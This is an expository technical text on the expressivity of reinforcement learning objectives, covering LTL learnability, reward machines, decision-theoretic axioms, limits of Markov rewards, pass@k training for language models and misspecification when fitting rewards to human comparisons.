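In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) studied when a learner that does not know the transition probabilities can be "probably approximately correct" (PAC). A PAC learner returns a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a limited number of samples. The limit may depend on the size of the environment and the desired accuracy, but not on the unknown probabilities. They proved that an LTL objective allows this guarantee if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the statement is true. "A happens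 on the first two steps" meets this condition, but "the learner eventually reaches the goal" and "the learner never leaves" do not.

Their example has a start state with two actions. One leads to the goal with a small probability $p$ and the other leads to a trap with the same probability. Otherwise, the learner stays where it is. Always choosing the right action reaches the goal eventually, with probability 1, however small $p$ is. But until the learner has seen at least one move out of the start state, it can only guess which action is which. To succeed with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is below one half, it needs at least

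$$N \geq \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. For a 90% chance of success, that is about 1,600 samples if $p$ is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since the learner does not know $p$, no finite number is safe. Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms on examples like this, and the number of samples they needed rose steeply as $p$ fell.

Discounting removes the problem by making the rare event add almost nothing to the expected return. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a discount factor of 0.9 and $p = 0.001$, the best policy has an expected return of about 0.01, so a wrong guess lowers the return by at most that much. The same insensitivity to the distant future prevents Markov reward from expressing "never leave".

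*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) turns this into a general condition. If an algorithm can compute a trajectory's value to any desired accuracy, some finite number of initial steps determines the value to that accuracy, and a learner can have a PAC guarantee. Many trajectory functions meet this condition, but the guarantee does not make them practical. The ten-state environment has about $10^{17}$ possible ten-step histories, and a trajectory function can assign each a different value.

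*Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) avoids infinite trajectories by fixing a time limit. It studies rewards for whole trajectories that do not split into rewards for single steps. One example task requires some number of $a$'s followed by the same number of $b$'s. A reward machine for this task would need more states as the time limit grew, because it would have to keep count.

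### Keeping the optimum without keeping the ranking

A translation between formalisms can be useful even if it preserves only the best policies. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) translates any LTL objective into a reward machine with long-run average rewards instead of discounted ones. Any policy that maximises this average also maximises the probability of satisfying the LTL objective. The result extends to ω-regular objectives, a broader class of conditions that finite automata can check on infinite sequences.

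Suppose a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. Limit average reward without memory cannot even make the right policies optimal, because a car that visits once and then drives on forever has the same average as one that never visits. A reward machine can count the visits and give a reward of 1 per step while the count is exactly one. The average is 1 if the car visits once and 0 if it never visits or visits more than once.

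This is consistent with the earlier finding that LTL can express rankings that neither reward machines nor limit average reward can. Part of the reason is that the translation combines memory with long-run averaging, which none of the six practical formalisms does, and allows policies to depend on history. The translation also does not reproduce the full LTL ranking.

In a small example, the learner starts at home and can wait there or go to a shop, from which it always returns home. The objective is to visit the shop infinitely often. Always going satisfies it, and so does flipping a coin each time, while always waiting fails. The translation selects one loop that satisfies the objective, "always go", and pays 1 per step until the learner deviates from it, then nothing. The coin-flipper is certain to deviate eventually, so its long-run average is 0:

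- LTL ranking: always go $\sim$ flip a coin $\succ$ always wait
- Ranking by average reward: always go $\succ$ flip a coin $\sim$ always wait

Both objectives rank "always go" highest. In general, the average reward under the translation never exceeds the probability of satisfying the LTL statement, and the two have the same maximum. A policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the maximum is therefore also within 0.01 of the best probability. Policies with much lower averages have no such guarantee, and a learner that still acts partly at random may get no credit for behaviour that already satisfies the objective.

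The translation can also produce a very large machine. It cannot depend on the transition probabilities, so the machine has to record which transitions have occurred so far. With 400 possible transitions, there are up to $2^{400}$ such records. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing their probabilities, a machine about the size of the automaton for the LTL statement is enough.

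The same work proves that a learner can find optimal policies in the limit. Its algorithm solves a series of discounted problems with increasing accuracy as the discount factor approaches 1. With probability 1, there is a round after which every policy it returns is optimal, but there is no bound on when that round comes. This is consistent with the impossibility result of Yang and colleagues, which concerns guarantees after finitely many samples.

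### Optimising functions of occupancy measures

Some objectives high in the diagram are tractable. Zahavy and colleagues showed how to minimise any convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) function of the occupancy measure by using an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm as a subroutine. In each round, their method sets rewards according to the function's slope at the average occupancy measure so far, uses the algorithm to find a good policy for those rewards, and adds that policy's occupancy measure to the average. With suitable ways of setting the rewards and finding the policy, the error after $K$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$.

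In the one-choice environment, suppose the aim is to pick A exactly half the time, so the function to minimise is $(p - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$, where $p$ is the probability of picking A. If the policies so far have picked A too often on average, the next reward favours B, and vice versa. Each round may produce "always A" or "always B", but the average of these policies approaches an even mix. No single Markov reward could make the even mix the only optimal policy, but changing the reward between rounds avoids this limitation.

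For functions that are not convex, the method gives only upper and lower bounds on the best value. Some of these functions are still easy to optimise. In outer nonlinear Markov reward, ordinary reinforcement learning can find the policies with the lowest and highest expected returns, and mixing their occupancy measures gives a policy for any return in between. The objective can then be optimised by finding where $f$ is highest on that interval, which is trivial when $f$ is the absolute value. With 30 or 40 expected returns instead of one, the search has 30 or 40 dimensions, and an arbitrary $f$ has no structure to guide it.

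### How the assumptions shape the comparison

The comparison covers only stationary policies. If policies may depend on history, some positive results fail, but every negative result still holds, because a formalism that could produce a ranking of the larger set of policies would also produce the ranking of the stationary policies within it.

In an environment with one state and two looping actions, A and B, one policy flips a coin at every step to choose its action, while another flips a coin once and repeats its first action forever. Both pick A with probability one half at every step, so their occupancy measures are identical. But if a reward machine gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent repeats its last action, their expected discounted returns are 4.5 and 9 with a discount factor of 0.9. Orderings of occupancy measures therefore can no longer express every objective that reward machines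 can. Orderings of trajectory lotteries still can, so the two kinds of ordering are no longer equivalent. Subramani and colleagues leave several of the other comparisons for history-dependent policies open.

The comparison also assumes a constant discount factor and does not restrict the functions that designers may apply to returns. Subramani and colleagues suggest repeating it with limited numerical precision, a cap on the number of reward functions, or a requirement that $f$ be continuous, increasing or computable.

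Such restrictions would also change the results for the practical formalisms. If $f$ had to be continuous, outer nonlinear Markov reward could no longer express "never leave", because a tiny probability of leaving would change the score only slightly. If $f$ had to be strictly increasing, it would preserve the order of expected returns, so outer nonlinear Markov reward would express exactly the same tasks as ordinary Markov reward.

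## When does a limit on what can be expressed lead to a misspecified reward?

A reward is misspecified if it does not match what its designer wanted. If a formalism cannot express a task, every objective written in that formalism is misspecified for that task to some degree. How much this matters depends on whether anyone has good reason to want such a task, and a classical theorem of decision theory seems to imply that, for many of these tasks, no one does.

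### The von Neumann-Morgenstern argument

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes. They proved that such preferences follow the expected value of some utility function (a number for each outcome) exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Two of these, Completeness and Transitivity, hold for every policy ordering by definition. The other two concern mixtures:

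- **Independence:** lottery $L$ is better than $M$ if and only if $L$ mixed with any third lottery $N$ is better than $M$ mixed with $N$ in the same proportions.
- **Continuity:** if $L$ is better than $M$ and $M$ is better than $N$, then some mixture of $L$ and $N$ is better than $M$ and some other mixture of them is worse.

Subramani and colleagues apply the theorem to reinforcement learning by treating whole trajectories as outcomes, so a utility function is a trajectory function. Suppose an environment allows only finitely many trajectories, and the designer judges policies only by the trajectory lotteries they produce. If no trajectory function can express the designer's ordering of policies, then every extension of that ordering to the lotteries that no policy produces violates Independence or Continuity.

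The task "pick A with probability at least one half, and otherwise be indifferent" violates Independence. "Always A" ties with a fair coin flip between A and B, since both meet the threshold. But mixing each equally with "always B" gives policies that pick A with probability 0.5 and 0.25, and only the first meets the threshold. Lexicographic priorities violate Continuity. Suppose a task ranks policies by their chance of picking A and uses the chance of picking C only to break ties. Then "B, then C" beats "B, then D", but mixing any chance of "A, then C" into "B, then D", however small, reverses the ranking.

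Subramani and colleagues conclude that someone who accepts both axioms might reasonably doubt whether formalisms beyond trajectory functions have much to offer. The doubt is weaker for objectives with constraints, which Bowling and colleagues show can also break both axioms. Suppose a taxi company wants the highest expected earnings, subject to an expected safety score of at least zero:

| Choice | Earnings | Safety score |
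|---|---|---|
| Slow trip | 5 | 0 |
| Fast trip | 10 | −1 |
| Wait | 0 | +1 |

The company prefers the slow trip because the fast one violates the constraint. If it mixes each trip equally with waiting, both mixtures satisfy the constraint, and the one with the fast trip earns more (5 against 2.5). The company's preference therefore reverses, which violates the Independence axiom. A defender of the axiom would tell the company to put a price on safety and maximise a single total, but that doesn't help if a regulator has set a limit and no price.

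### From trajectory functions to Markov rewards

The theorem supports trajectory functions, which are far more expressive than Markov rewards. Given only the four axioms, Bowling and colleagues note, one can define the reward for a transition as the utility it adds to the history so far, but this reward may depend on the entire history. To get a Markov reward, they add a fifth axiom, Temporal $\gamma$-Indifference. In terms of utilities, it requires that for any transition $t$ and any two histories $h_1$ and $h_2$ that could follow it,

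$$u(t \cdot h_1) - u(t \cdot h_2) = \gamma(t)\,[u(h_1) - u(h_2)],$$

where $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that may vary with the transition. What has already happened can shrink the difference between two futures, but it cannot reverse their order.

The task of acting differently in two alternating states breaks this axiom. In the right state, B is better than A if the learner chose A in the left state, but A is better if it chose B, so each action would need a higher utility than the other. Reward machines and trajectory functions can both express this task, so Independence and Continuity do not rule it out. Wanting a learner to alternate also does not seem irrational.

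Even preferences that satisfy every axiom may require a discount factor that varies. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, derives from seven axioms a score in which each state-action pair has its own discount factor, which may exceed 1 as long as the distant future eventually counts for less. In his example, someone walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. The low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50, and the walker can jump down a level but not climb back up. Pitis also assigns values to several routes with jumps. With a constant discount factor of 0.9, a reward that fits the best plans gives the high path a value of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. No other constant discount factor avoids the reversal.

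Pitis also proves that for any constant discount factor, some Markov reward gives the optimal policy its correct value and keeps it optimal. A learner that finds this policy therefore does what the designer wanted, but one that doesn't find it may choose the worse of two suboptimal plans.

### Goals that a Markov reward cannot capture

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate warn that results from decision theory carry over to reinforcement learning only in some cases. Decision theorists commonly assume that the set of outcomes is finite, that preferences cover all lotteries, and that any utility function is allowed. In reinforcement learning, however, there may be infinitely many trajectories, policies can produce only some of the lotteries, and many utility functions do not correspond to any Markov reward. Skalse and Abate examine three kinds of task that designers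 might plausibly want.

**Several objectives.** If a task depends on the expected returns of several reward functions, a single Markov reward can reproduce its policy ordering only if some weighted sum of those reward functions does. This excludes most other ways of combining objectives, such as judging a policy by the lowest of its expected returns. In the one-choice environment, suppose one reward function gives a reward of 1 for A and another gives a reward of 1 for B. The lowest expected return is then the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, so a coin flip is best. No Markov reward can make the coin flip the only best policy, because its expected return is linear in $p$. The task also violates Independence, because "always A" and "always B" tie while a mixture of them beats both.

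A risk-averse person may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists model this with a concave utility function, which rises more slowly as the return grows. If utility is the square root of the return, the certain return has a utility of about 2.24 and the gamble an expected utility of about 1.66. These preferences satisfy all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Yet Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trajectory in the same way, their returns can differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. Therefore, no Markov reward can have returns equal to the square roots of another's, except in trivial cases. In a tree-shaped environment, where each trajectory ends at its own leaf, the designer can avoid the problem by giving the transformed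 return as a reward at the leaves. This requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the resulting reward may fail in another one.

"Always be able to return to the start" is a condition on the options a learner keeps open, whether or not it uses them. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. In any one environment, a designer can list the states from which return is possible and write an ordinary reward that gives the right ordering. The comparison by Subramani and colleagues allows a different reward for each environment, so modal tasks do not count against Markov reward there. But if a modal task really depends on what is possible, no single Markov reward expresses it in all environments. A reward written for a simulator could be correct there and misspecified on a real robot, where different states may be impossible to leave.

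Of these, risk aversion is the clearest case against treating Markov reward as a standard of rationality. The objections to Independence are more contested, but language model training now provides an example with obvious practical value.

### Success in at least one of $k$ attempts

A programmer with automatic tests can ask a language model for several solutions and keep one that works. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts is correct. If the model solves prompt $x$ with probability $p(x)$ on each attempt, then

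$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - (1-p(x))^k\right],$$

where the average is over prompts. Suppose there are two equally likely prompts, each with one right and one wrong response:

| Policy | Success on prompt 1 | Success on prompt 2 | pass@1 | pass@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Specialist 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The generalist produces an equal mixture of the two specialists' trajectories, so any trajectory function gives it the average of their scores. If the specialists tie, the generalist must tie with them. Pass@2 violates Independence because it ranks the generalist higher, but a user who can check two answers has good reason to prefer the generalist.

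Outer nonlinear Markov reward also cannot express pass@2, because it must rank policies equally if they have the same weighted sum of the two success rates, whereas pass@2 ranks policies by how close their pair of success rates is to $(1,1)$. Outer multi-objective RL can express pass@2 with one reward function per prompt. Alternatively, one can redefine the environment so that a trajectory contains all $k$ attempts, and give a reward of 1 if any of them is correct. The learner must then make each attempt without seeing the others.

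A model that always answers correctly is best under both pass@1 and pass@k, so the choice between them matters only while the model is imperfect. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) describes experiments in which Yue and colleagues compared language models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. As $k$ grew, the original model eventually overtook the trained one on pass@k. Later work has linked this to a loss of variety in the trained model's answers.

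*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) makes the case for training on pass@k directly, because users often request several responses and look for a good one. *RSPO* (2025) proposes a method for this, as do Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*. The latter tested theirs on two small open models with MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. The figures below are percentages of problems solved:

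| Model | Trained for | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | pass@1 | 22.2 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | pass@8 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | pass@1 | 51.2 | 55.4 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | pass@8 | 48.6 | 59.0 | 61.9 |

Each model did better on the measure it was trained for. The method lets the reward for one answer depend on the others in the same batch, which no fixed reward for single answers could do. For instance, with two attempts and $k=2$, a wrong answer earns as much as a right one if the other attempt is right.

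*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa et al., 2026) explains why pass@1 can fall as pass@k rises. On a single prompt $x$, the two measures never conflict, since both increase with $p(x)$, the probability that the model solves it. But training on pass@k multiplies each prompt's contribution to the update by $k(1-p(x))^{k-1}$. For $k=8$, this weight is about 3.8 for a prompt the model solves 10% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time. All prompts share the model's parameters, so a change that helps with the hard ones can make the model worse at the others.

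### Fitting a reward to a task outside its class

Designers often fit a reward to people's comparisons of example behaviours, because judging an attempt can be much easier than writing a reward for it. Subramani and colleagues point out that many of these methods assume a Markov reward. If no Markov reward can express the task, collecting more data cannot remove the resulting error in the fitted reward.

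The two alternating states make this easy to calculate. (The calculation is an illustration and not a published experiment.) A person always prefers the mismatched policies AB and BA to the matched policies AA and BB. The data contain the four possible comparisons equally often, and a standard logistic model fits a Markov reward to them. If the preferred policy's expected return exceeds the other's by $d$, the loss for that comparison is

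$$\ell(d) = \ln(1 + e^{-d}).$$

For any Markov reward, $J(AB) + J(BA) = J(AA) + J(BB)$, so the four differences sum to zero. Because $\ell$ is convex, their average loss is at least $\ell(0) = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$, with equality only if all four differences are zero. The best fit therefore gives all four policies the same return, regardless of the number of comparisons.

Uneven data can produce a worse result than indifference. Suppose three quarters of the comparisons are against BB and one quarter are against AA, with AB and BA appearing equally often. The best fit gives AB and BA the same return, with BB lower by $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ and AA higher by the same amount. A learner that maximises this reward will choose A in both states, which is one of the two policies the person always rejected, even though every answer in the data was correct. The fitted reward penalises B because BB lost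 so often, and it cannot represent that B is bad only when combined with another B.

Misspecification caused by limited expressivity differs from choosing the wrong reward when a right one exists, as when someone in the one-choice environment wants A but rewards B. Better data or a correction by the designer can fix that mistake. Limited expressivity is also a different problem from over-optimisation, which *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2024) studies. In over-optimisation, a proxy reward that tracks the true reward at first can stop doing so as the learner optimises it harder, even when both are Markov rewards. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) analyses a failure of generalisation, in which a learned reward is accurate on its training data but wrong about the behaviour that optimising it produces.

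In the example with equally frequent comparisons, the fit is poor even on the training data, which is a possible warning sign. If people consistently agree on their answers but the loss stays high as the data grow, the class of rewards may be too narrow. Inconsistent answers can also keep the loss high, so a designer would need to repeat some comparisons to find out which is the cause.

### What more memory can repair

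Adding the last action to the state solves the alternating task in the same way as a reward machine's memory does. The same approach works for risk aversion over a fixed number of steps if the state records the time and the return so far. The designer can then set each step's reward to the utility it adds. Bowling and colleagues likewise suggest a richer state for objectives that violate their fifth axiom.

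Extra memory does not help with thresholds on probabilities or with pass@k. Text generation is a clear example, because the state already contains the whole history. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) explains that a language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) given the prompt and all the tokens before it, and a verifier gives a single reward to the complete response. A reward on the final state can therefore depend on anything in the response, but the generalist still ties with the specialists because the score remains an average over single responses.

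For objectives like this, the designer has to change how the score combines expected returns. Skalse and Abate suggest using gradient ascent on the policy's parameters to increase any differentiable function of several expected returns. Training on pass@k follows this pattern, with each prompt's success rate as one of the expected returns. The designer knows how many attempts the user will make, so can specify the nonlinear function without learning it from data. A verifier or learned model is needed only to judge each response.

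Learning the form of the objective is harder. Subramani and colleagues describe existing work as preliminary, citing Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) on reward machines, Neider and Gavran (2018) on LTL formulas, and Wu and colleagues (2023) on limit average rewards. Skalse and Abate also cite a 2022 method by Abate and colleagues for learning automata that describe tasks. Learned reward machines and LTL formulas could capture the objective "act differently in two states". But they and limit average reward are special cases of trajectory functions, so none could capture a preference for the generalist. Comparisons between single responses would not reveal that preference, so people would have to compare batches of responses or state directly how they plan to use the responses.
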